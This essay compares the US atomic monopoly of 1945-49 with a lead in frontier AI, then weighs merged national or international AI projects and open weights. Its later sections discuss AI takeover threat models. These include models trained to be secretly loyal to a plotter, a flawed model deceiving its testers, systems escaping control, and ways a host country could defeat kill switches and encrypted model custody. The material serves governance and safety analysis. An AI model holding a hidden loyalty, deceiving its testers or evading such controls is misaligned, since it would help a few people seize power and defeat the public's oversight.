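The US government kept the size of its arsenal secret for decades. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official counts. The table compares them with the numbers military planners wanted at about the same time.

| Year | Bombs in the stockpile | What planners wanted | Bombs needed |
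|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | The Army Air Forces' request, September | 123 at least, ideally 466 |
| 1946 | 9 | A study of attacks on 20 Soviet cities, January | 196 |
| 1947 | 13 | War plan Broiler, opening attack on 24 cities | 34 |
| 1948 | 50 | The bomber commander's minimum for success | 200 |
| 1949 | 170 | War plan Trojan, 70 cities | 133 or 147, depending on the account |
| 1950 | 299 | War plan Offtackle, first stage, 104 cities | 220 |

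The counts for 1946 to 1948 are for the end of June. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, including 32 bombs for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but even those are far below what commanders thought they needed.

Most of the early bombs were kept as sets of parts. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*, an official history, 39 trained people needed more than two days to put one together. The scientists who knew how to do it left after the Bikini tests in the summer of 1946, and for the next six to eight months nobody could assemble a bomb. "We were plain bluffing," said Gilbert Dorland, the colonel in charge of the stockpile.

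The aircraft, crews and assembly teams needed to use the bombs were also scarce. Strategic Air Command, the new bomber force, had 23 planes that could carry an atomic bomb at the end of 1946 and about 35 in the spring of 1948. It had six trained atomic crews in January 1948. When the Berlin crisis began that March, the only bomb assembly team was in the Pacific preparing for more tests. The first bomb would have taken about five days to reach its bomber group, and delivering 20 bombs would probably have taken more than a month.

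By 1949 the United States had enough bombs for Trojan, but it could not deliver many of them. Battle (2026) reports in *Atomic Cowboys* that only 44 percent of the command's aircraft were ready for combat that year. Analysts who examined Offtackle in early 1950 found that the command could support a third of the planned flights. They expected it to lose half its bombers in a daylight attack, or a third at night.

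George Kenney, who led the command until October 1948, was the commander who wanted at least 200 bombs, all delivered at once. If the last two counts in the table are also for midyear and production was steady between them, the stockpile reached 200 in late September 1949, about four weeks after the Soviet test.

Secrecy hid these weaknesses from the Americans who most needed to know about them. James Forrestal, later the first Secretary of Defense, admitted while running the navy that he didn't know how many bombs there were. Officials didn't tell the maker of the B-45 bomber how large the bomb was, and the finished plane couldn't carry it. Truman learned the number of bombs from General Eisenhower in September 1946, and believed that the half-dozen or so left after the Bikini tests were "enough to win a war". When he heard more in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness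 quoted in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the country's atomic energy law, complained in a 1949 speech that hardly anyone could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of the speech.

Stalin was better informed than most of them. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency notes that he knew from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and perhaps from other spies, that the American stockpile was small.

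### A date that everyone got wrong

The holder of a lead has to know roughly when it will end to use it in time. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk about a 1949 American intelligence report that put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The CIA repeated much the same forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. A weather plane had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

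Some earlier forecasts were more accurate. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years. In March 1948, military planners assumed that the Soviet Union would still have no bomb in 1952.

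The American government therefore expected its monopoly to last about twice as long as it did. This is a problem for plans to race ahead in AI and then spend the last few months of the lead on safety. A leader that overestimated its lead by a similar proportion would not yet have stopped to do the safety work when its rival caught up.

### Offering to give up the bomb

The United States could have shared control of the bomb, and some of Truman's advisers wanted to. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the departing Secretary of War, proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly. The United States would offer to stop making bombs and lock away those it had, if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop too. The cabinet was divided, and Truman chose to work through the United Nations instead.

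A group under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later led the Atomic Energy Commission, produced a detailed plan in March 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what each government intended to do with them. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage uranium mines and dangerous plants everywhere, and license safer work such as medical research. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain only a limited head start.

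Bernard Baruch, the financier Truman chose to present the American position, changed the plan before taking it to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. Under his version, the United States would hand over its knowledge and its bombs in stages, as the controls came into force.

Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet reply five days later. It called for countries to ban and destroy all atomic weapons at once, included no real inspection, and kept the veto.

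Each proposal required one side to go first in giving up something it couldn't recover. Baruch's plan for a staged handover required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreigners and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. This kept American options open by closing Soviet ones, since Soviet scientists would have lost years if the Americans then backed out. The Soviet counter-proposal did the reverse by requiring the Americans to destroy their bombs and trust a government that wouldn't let anyone check whether it was building its own.

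Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made a similar criticism in 1946. He wanted the United States to commit to disclosing information and destroying bombs on a fixed date, or in return for specified steps by others, instead of "at our unfettered discretion". Baruch was furious and denied that he had proposed letting the United States set the timetable alone. Truman dismissed Wallace that September. The Americans had exploded two bombs at Bikini during the talks, which did not reassure the Soviet delegates. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan had no chance of passing the Security Council.

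Historians disagree about whether any plan could have worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises the work of Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who describe the years just after the war as a rare moment when influential people seriously considered giving up the monopoly. They blame the idea's failure on the developing Cold War, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Gromyko was more pessimistic, recalling decades later that Stalin would never have abandoned his bomb and was sure that Truman would not give up his (quoted in Asterisk).

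Gromyko's account fits the dates better. Stalin ordered an all-out programme on 20 August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Better terms might have tested Soviet intentions and left the Americans less open to blame, but they probably wouldn't have produced an agreement while Stalin was in power.

The monopoly doesn't seem to have helped the negotiations either. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the superpowers negotiated once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. This is evidence against the idea that a rival makes concessions most readily when it is far behind. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which Robichaud attributes to security guarantees, export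 controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a widespread belief that countries shouldn't acquire them. Most of these developed after the monopoly ended.

The monopoly also narrowed the choices of an ally, Britain. British scientists had helped to build the bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 forbade sharing the bomb's secrets with any other country. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. It might have wanted a bomb anyway, but losing access to the American programme made the decision easier.

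### The case for attacking first

A preventive war was the only option that might have made the monopoly permanent. Its supporters argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that a war between two nuclear powers was likely sooner or later, and that it would be far worse than a war against a country without nuclear weapons. They concluded that the United States should confront the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic weapons. Some hoped that an ultimatum would make war unnecessary.

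Prominent figures made these arguments. Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany, and threaten to destroy their cities if they refused.

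Truman's government had practical reasons to refuse. According to Battle, it had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and its bomber crews worked from old and often inaccurate target information. Officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that Trojan would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. By American counts, the Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 divisions, against fewer than 20 Western ones. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista later argued that many Soviet divisions were badly under strength, but American leaders in the 1940s could not count on that.

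Many officials also thought a surprise attack would be wrong and doubted that Americans would support one. In November 1948, the National Security Council advised that the Soviet Union was not planning a war and that war would most likely start by miscalculation. If that was right, an ultimatum was more likely to cause a war than to prevent one.

Some of the most public calls for preventive war came only after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for saying he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman told the country on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war. By then the American arsenal was large enough for the attack that some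 had wanted in 1946, but the Soviet Union could begin to strike back.

The two countries have not fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet test, so a preventive attack would have killed millions of people to avert a war that did not happen. This outcome is not conclusive, because luck played a part. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, says we are lucky that nothing like the Cuban missile crisis happened later, when both sides had mature nuclear forces. But the argument for attacking depended entirely on war being inevitable, and the people who believed that were at least much too confident.

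### Berlin and the limits of a threat

The monopoly did not always work as a threat. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, that if the Soviets kept stalling he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". Their conference ended without an agreement. The monopoly also did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

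The most serious test came that June, when the Soviet Union cut off rail, road and barge traffic to the western half of Berlin. In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used against Hiroshima, to bases in England. Carl Spaatz, a retired air force general, wrote in *Newsweek* that one group of B-29s with atomic bombs was as powerful as 79,200 ordinary bombers from the last war. But the planes in England couldn't carry atomic bombs, and their crews thought they were on a training exercise. Truman also refused to give the air force custody of the bombs, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

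West Berlin survived the blockade because American and British crews flew in about 2.5 million tons of food, coal and other supplies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had predicted that the airlift couldn't last, but the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949. The first bombers in England that could carry atomic weapons didn't arrive until two months later.

Battle calls the American atomic force of these years a "paper tiger", which fairly describes what it could have done at short notice, but a weak force can still deter. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the cargo planes, perhaps partly because they feared an atomic war. Stalin knew the stockpile was small, but a few bombs on Moscow would still have been a catastrophe, and he also had to consider the industrial power the United States could mobilise in a long war. Nobody can measure how much each of these fears mattered.

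David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) argues that the American bomb probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force but less willing to compromise, because its leaders didn't want to seem afraid. If so, the monopoly helped prevent a war but made a settlement harder to reach.

The monopoly did give Truman one valuable option, to spend less on defence. The Army Air Forces shrank from about 2.25 million people at the war's end to 303,000 by May 1947. In 1948 the armed services asked for $29 billion for the following budget, and Truman held his request to $14.24 billion. Meanwhile his government started the Marshall Plan, which spent about $13 billion on rebuilding Europe. The government might not have felt able to do all this if the Soviet Union had also had the bomb. But Truman was relying on a nuclear force much weaker than most of his officials realised. After war began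 in Korea in 1950, the United States more than tripled its military budget.

### A larger arsenal and a second lead

The United States could also use its head start to build more and better bombs. Production was slow at first because parts and skilled workers were scarce and, as one of Groves's senior officers recalled, nobody wanted to stockpile an obsolete design. New designs tested in the spring of 1948 solved much of the problem. Norris, Cochran and Arkin report in *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* that one change produced 75 percent more explosive power from the same amount of material. Mass production began in March 1949, five months before the monopoly ended.

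After the Soviet test, Truman had to decide whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing methods would probably detect a test, and that if another country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. This was a good argument for waiting, because the United States would have given up little while it found out what the Soviet Union would do.

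In January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet one, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on. His opinion deserves a lot of weight, though he was predicting Stalin's response and had not witnessed such a decision. If he was right, a promise of restraint would have failed, but the Americans could have learned that without losing much.

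The American test of November 1952 released about 500 times as much energy as each of the Bikini bombs. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. Norris finds that the Soviet Union also eventually matched later American advances in missiles, accuracy and miniaturisation, and that the United States could neither keep its superiority nor use it. By 1961 the United States had 22,229 nuclear weapons and was more vulnerable to nuclear attack than when it had nine.

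### Spies, uranium and the Soviet timetable

Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, did the same. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet scientists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which suggests that they could have built a bomb without the stolen plans by about then. By that estimate, perfect secrecy would have extended the monopoly from four years to five or six. The United States would still have lost it two or three years earlier than American intelligence expected.

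The spies couldn't supply uranium, which was scarce in the Soviet Union at the end of the war. Soviet teams found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, and Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, reportedly thought it saved about a year. Even with the design, Soviet engineers and prisoners took four years to build the necessary mines, reactors and chemical plants.

It is harder to judge whether the monopoly itself made the Soviet Union hurry. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943, but the programme was small until the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Stalin gave his order within two weeks of the second attack. The attacks showed that the bomb worked and that a rival had it and would use it. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb after learning either fact, so the timing of his order can't show how much of his haste came from being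 behind.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that software is hard to detect, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that the comparison can still supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies are unlikely to work, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

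That seems right, but the review can't show how good the analogy is overall. Hatz included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and offer recommendations for AI, so the sample leaves out most people who think the comparison is worthless. The value of the American monopoly as evidence depends on how closely AI resembles the bomb in each relevant respect.

American planes detected the first Soviet test within five days, but training a dangerous AI model produces no such signal. Chips are easier to track than training, and Mauricio Baker, one author in the review, thinks inspectors could make the problem about as manageable as nuclear arms control by concentrating on hardware. Others point out that chips, unlike uranium, aren't radioactive. An AI leader might therefore know how many chips its rival had but misjudge the rival's progress as badly as the CIA misjudged the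 Soviet Union's in 1949.

Rivals can copy AI much faster than the Soviet Union could copy the bomb. After Fuchs passed on the design, Soviet workers still needed years to produce enough plutonium for a single bomb. Someone who stole a frontier model could run it the same day on chips they already had, though they would need many more to use it as widely as its owner. Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project is in Hatz's review, expects important AI ideas to leak even from a laboratory with the security of Los Alamos. He therefore rejects plans that delay safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for it. The history of the monopoly supports him, and AI rivals would if anything be closer behind than the Soviet Union was.

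A lead in AI might last longer than the US nuclear monopoly did, because AI systems may be able to improve themselves. Having 170 bombs did not help American scientists design the next one, and Soviet scientists could catch up by solving the same problems a few years later. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead might grow by itself, and the leader could gain a permanent advantage without a preventive war, as the United States never could. Someone who expects very rapid self-improvement can therefore reasonably give less weight to the Soviet Union's success in catching up.

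AI also differs from the bomb in who owns it. The American government owned the bombs, the factories and the laboratories, and only the president could order an attack, though officials still spent years arguing about who should have custody of the weapons. Today competing private companies own the leading AI models, so a president who wanted to use up the lead or trade it away would first need control over them. Companies also make money from their models, whereas the bomb was useful mainly as a threat. An AI lead could therefore bring wealth and influence that the atomic monopoly did not, which would make it more valuable but also harder to give up.

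The last difference is that a bomb stored in New Mexico, apart from accidents, posed little danger to the United States, so Truman could keep his options open for four years with almost no risk from the bombs themselves. A developer that fears losing control of its AI can't keep its options open that safely, because it may have to build and run the dangerous system to get the lead, and every month it spends staying ahead could add to the risk.

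## Placing frontier AI in one joint project

A joint project would give one or more governments control over frontier AI, much as the US government's ownership of the atomic bomb let Truman decide what to do with it. Supporters say that whoever ran the project could slow down without losing the lead to a domestic competitor. Critics say that the people in charge of the only frontier project would gain more power than anyone could later take back.

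### Three kinds of merger

The best-known call for a national project is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the industry's supplies a "DX" rating, the top priority in American defence procurement.

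Despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the recommendation doesn't call for AI companies to merge their work. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left this to the executive branch. Several competing contractors could carry out the programme, in which case their race would continue with public money.

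Others have debated full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every revolution in communications technology eventually leads to calls for central management, always with the same argument.

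*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes merging frontier projects into a partnership between companies and allied democratic governments, led by the United States. Chipmakers would sell the partnership their most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else. Companies could join, or build smaller models and products based on the partnership's models. The number of frontier projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. The paper concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than a market and might push everyone towards a single approach to training.

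Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a more detailed plan, including a draft treaty, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) favours this precedent over the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

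The proposed "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent, enough to settle most questions alone, and the other founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that refrained from unauthorised frontier training, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Major decisions, such as what values to give the models and when to release them, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

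Without the requirement for the founders' agreement, the United States could reach a two-thirds majority on its own. Companies could buy up to 23 percent of the shares but could not vote. If they bought all 23 percent, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or about 68 percent. The need to win over five other founders would then be the only check on Washington in the vote, and the draft treaty omits that requirement.

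The most centralized option would give an international body exclusive rights. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one laboratory be allowed to train models above about 10^24 operations, the same ceiling MIRI's draft treaty would impose on everyone. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe. If that failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Its scientists' work would be compartmentalized, and they would face prison for revealing secrets and agree not to do similar work after leaving.

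| | Commission's national programme | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States | Nine founders; others may buy in, including China | Any country that signs |
| Voting | None specified | Weighted by shares | None specified |
| Owner of the models | Not specified | The project | Not specified; signatories share the benefits |
| Outsiders | Not mentioned | A share of profits if they stop frontier training; otherwise no AI-related trade | No advanced chips or equipment to make them |

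The plan for MAGIC has no voting rule, which is a serious gap because somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to build on. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight". That could mean one vote per country, votes weighted by population or a veto for each superpower, which would produce very different institutions.

Some proposals with similar names would add a frontier developer instead of merging the existing ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China build frontier AI together. The European think tank CFG proposes a "CERN for AI" controlled by its member countries, which would initially be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht stresses how hard it would be for such countries to compete, since even companies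 close to the frontier are struggling. These projects might give their members more choices, but they wouldn't end a race.

Governments have so far shown more interest in supervising AI development than in merging it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. A few executives have gone a little further. In a January 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis said that he would probably back a joint pause and that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI approached (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

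### Slowing down without losing to a neighbour

A merged American project would have no domestic competitors close behind, so its head would have less reason to skip precautions and could stop training at short notice with only foreign rivals to consider. This is the clearest gain in option value for anyone who wants to be able to pause late in development.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the fullest analysis of whether the benefits of a merger outweigh the drawbacks. It accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western developers, but doubts that the reduction would be large. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. Competition also does some good, because developers look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible. For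 example, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic pointed out the flaws in OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity. An outside expert might have made the same point, but few have comparable models to test.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If four equal companies merged, the joint project would have four times the compute of each. If a developer's effective resources normally grow twelvefold a year, a fourfold increase equals about seven months of progress. But China might merge its own companies in response, which could cancel the gain. Forethought adds that bureaucracy could slow the American project, and that China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

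A joint project might also be politically harder to stop. If a government merges its AI companies to beat China, the project's leaders will struggle to explain why they are pausing just before they succeed. This problem is especially severe for the commission's plan, which describes the programme's purpose as racing. Its leaders' option to wait would be worth nothing because, like the widget factory's managers who build whatever the price, they would go ahead regardless.

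### One set of secrets

A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break into, and it could use the government's best protection. Both would help it keep the lead it would need to pause development.

Forethought thinks a merged project's models would be harder to steal but a more tempting target. A rival that now spreads its spies over several companies would concentrate on one project, and might attack sooner, before the defences were ready. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to get into than several small ones. The government could also protect several separate companies itself, or require them to meet a high security standard.

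Merging the companies' AI projects would probably do more to keep models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger reason to try. If China is the main worry, better security at the existing companies might work about as well without a merger.

### No one to compare with and nowhere to go

A flawed training method in a single joint project would affect every frontier model, whereas a mistake at one of several companies need not affect the others. Researchers would also have no independently built system to compare with the flawed models. If the flaw made the models deceive their testers, the best tools for finding it might have the same flaw.

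People would also lose the ability to leave and start a competitor. Anthropic's founders did this when they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, and they could because investors were willing to fund them and chipmakers were willing to supply them. Under MAGIC, employees' contracts would forbid it, and the law would ban the training a competitor would need to do. Customers would also have less choice. Forethought expects a single project to give the public less access to advanced AI, because companies now release better products partly to keep up with each other.

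The project would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, since those companies would all have to deal with the same president. Supporters might see this as proper democratic control. But it would remove one of the few organisations able to give the public good evidence that the government was misusing AI.

### How rulers could come to need fewer people

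In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but gave up after three days, partly because officers refused to storm the Russian parliament. A regime can fall if enough soldiers, police and officials refuse orders, and AI that did their work would take away that protection.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 50 people and each has a 95 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is about 8 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to five, the chance that all of them cooperate rises to about 77 percent. Real conspirators watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent and the true difference may be smaller, but the smaller plot still has fewer people who could stop it by refusing.

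*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone inside an AI developer could train models to be secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass that loyalty on to the successors they help build. Or a few people could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone who might resist.

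AI could also make such a regime last, so a coup could end in lock-in. Dictators grow old, their generals plot against them, and their successors often change course. AI systems could watch for plots continuously and would have no careers or families to protect. A ruler could also train them to keep following his instructions after his death.

A single project would make it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties and to keep exclusive access to them. Forethought points out that the project would have no competitor with similar models and no commercial pressure to sell its best ones. Fewer independent experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty. If several companies were developing frontier AI, a plotter would have to control most of them or stay well ahead of the rest.

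Davidson and his colleagues propose that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the developer's own leaders or the head of state. Independent experts would check models for hidden loyalties, and companies would restrict and record their employees' use of the most powerful systems. More than one branch of government would have access to advanced AI, and the armed forces would avoid depending on a single supplier.

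Most of these safeguards, except for the choice of suppliers, could also work inside a joint project. But whoever can retrain a model can remove its refusal to help. A training rule therefore protects better against a president acting alone than against one who has the support of the project's managers. To address this, Intelsat for AGI proposes giving several governments a vote on the models' values, including a rule against loyalty to any one country or person.

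### Forethought's verdict and the case for merging

Forethought concludes that merging Western AI projects is "probably net bad", because the danger from concentrated power outweighs the benefits, most of which regulation could achieve without a merger. It calls this a very uncertain best guess and lists ways it could be wrong. Governments might be unable to secure several companies or regulate them well. China might not speed up in response to a merger. Somebody might design a single project with reliable checks, although Forethought had seen no convincing plan for one.

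Supporters of centralisation can question whether today's competition is the right baseline, since recursive self-improvement could end it by putting one company permanently ahead. The world would then have a single project anyway, run by a chief executive nobody elected. A project that several governments oversee would spread power more widely than that.

Forethought answers that this outcome is not inevitable. High training costs favour fewer developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. A government could also make the leader sell its competitors older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, this would keep competitors within about 11 months of the leader. The rule seems workable while progress is steady. If AI made research ten times as fast, competitors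 could still be only about a month behind, but officials would have to enforce each sale within weeks.

Supporters have a better argument about loss of control. If four projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of building a system that escapes control, the chance that at least one does is about 34 percent. A single project could carry a 30 percent risk and still be safer than the four combined. The gain is smaller if all four use similar methods, because they would tend to fail or succeed together. A single project that could also pause could reduce the danger further, and its slowness, which Forethought counts as a drawback, might then be an advantage.

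The disagreement depends heavily on how likely people think loss of control is. Suppose a merger would reduce that chance by a third but add 5 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. The merger would be worthwhile only if the initial chance of losing control was above 15 percent. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so its conclusion is consistent with its view of the risk. Someone who accepted Kokotajlo's or MIRI's view could use the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

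The organisation's 2026 proposal instead tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, though its author remains worried about bureaucracy and concentrated power. The two views are compatible, because the 2024 analysis is mainly about a project closely tied to the US government, while the 2026 proposal gives other democracies votes, data centres and switches. Much of the case for a joint project therefore depends on whether those checks would hold once the project had built very powerful AI.

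### Undoing a merger

An AI monopoly would be easier to break up than an industrial one in one respect, because engineers could copy its model for several new companies in hours. When American courts split Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, each refinery or network could go to only one successor. An AI company's chips and staff would also have to be divided, which would take longer than copying the model but is possible.

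It would be hard to find anyone able to order the breakup of a joint project. The US government could break up Standard Oil and AT&T because it was separate from them and more powerful. A national AI project would belong to the government itself, so its leaders would have to give up their own advantage. An international project is more promising because its members have reasons to restrain one another.

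A right to leave would help a country only if it could do something useful outside the project. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI contains no withdrawal clause. The project would own the models, and a country that left and trained a frontier model without permission would lose its AI-related trade. After a few years in the project, it might also have no laboratory capable of training one. Letting each departing member take a copy of the latest model would solve this, but it would restart the race and spread the dangerous systems the project was meant to contain. Letting members take an older model instead, as in the sales rule for competitors, would reduce the danger without leaving them helpless.

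An expiry date could force members to reconsider the arrangement. Forethought's treaty would be temporary, with a permanent arrangement due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The original Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The American company Comsat held about 61 percent under the temporary agreement of 1964, but the permanent agreement of 1973 limited any member to 40 percent of the votes.

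But the United States needed other countries' ground stations and customers to make a satellite network useful. A country with AGI might need its partners much less, and the draft would let it delay the new negotiation until five years after AGI arrived. The draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members can't agree, in which case the United States would presumably keep its majority. A deadline before AGI would give the partners more to bargain with, as would a rule that the monopoly ends unless members vote to renew it.

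Forethought's most original safeguards divide physical control. Half the project's compute would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed, each founder would hold part of the encrypted models, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, similar to those in *AI 2040*. These measures should deter the United States from taking over the project, at least while the models are in storage.

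The other founders' safeguards would be weaker once the models were running. A data centre has to decrypt a model to use it, if only inside the chips, so the founders would depend on the host country being unable to tamper with the hardware. A kill switch would work only if they noticed a takeover before the host disabled the switch or copied the model. Even then, it would stop the project without giving anyone a way to continue independently.

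A government can usually merge its AI companies later, but separating them after a merger could be much harder. This is a reason to design a joint project now but delay creating it. Forethought warns that delay is risky too, since the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments may struggle to pay for a bigger one. Companies might also become too powerful to merge against their will.

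Forethought suggests two arrangements that would give up less. Companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval for each much larger training run, or a central project could do the initial training and safety tests and let several companies adapt the models and sell access. Requiring approval would be easier to reverse, because every company would keep the staff and equipment to train its own models. If the government later decided central control was a mistake, it could remove the requirement and the companies could go back to competing.

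## Releasing open weights against concentrated control

A joint project would give one body control over the best models, whereas supporters of open weights want control spread widely. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can keep a copy. Neither the developer nor a government can easily withdraw that copy, raise its price or change how it behaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and says those who depend on a company's permission are like serfs. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that relying only on closed systems would centralise control and could spread the benefits of AI unequally.

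Publishing weights is also irreversible. This protects users' option to keep a model, but it means nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most advanced model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners, who used it to defend against hackers. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Willison's script, which queried Fable 5 every minute, got its last answer at 9:58 that evening.

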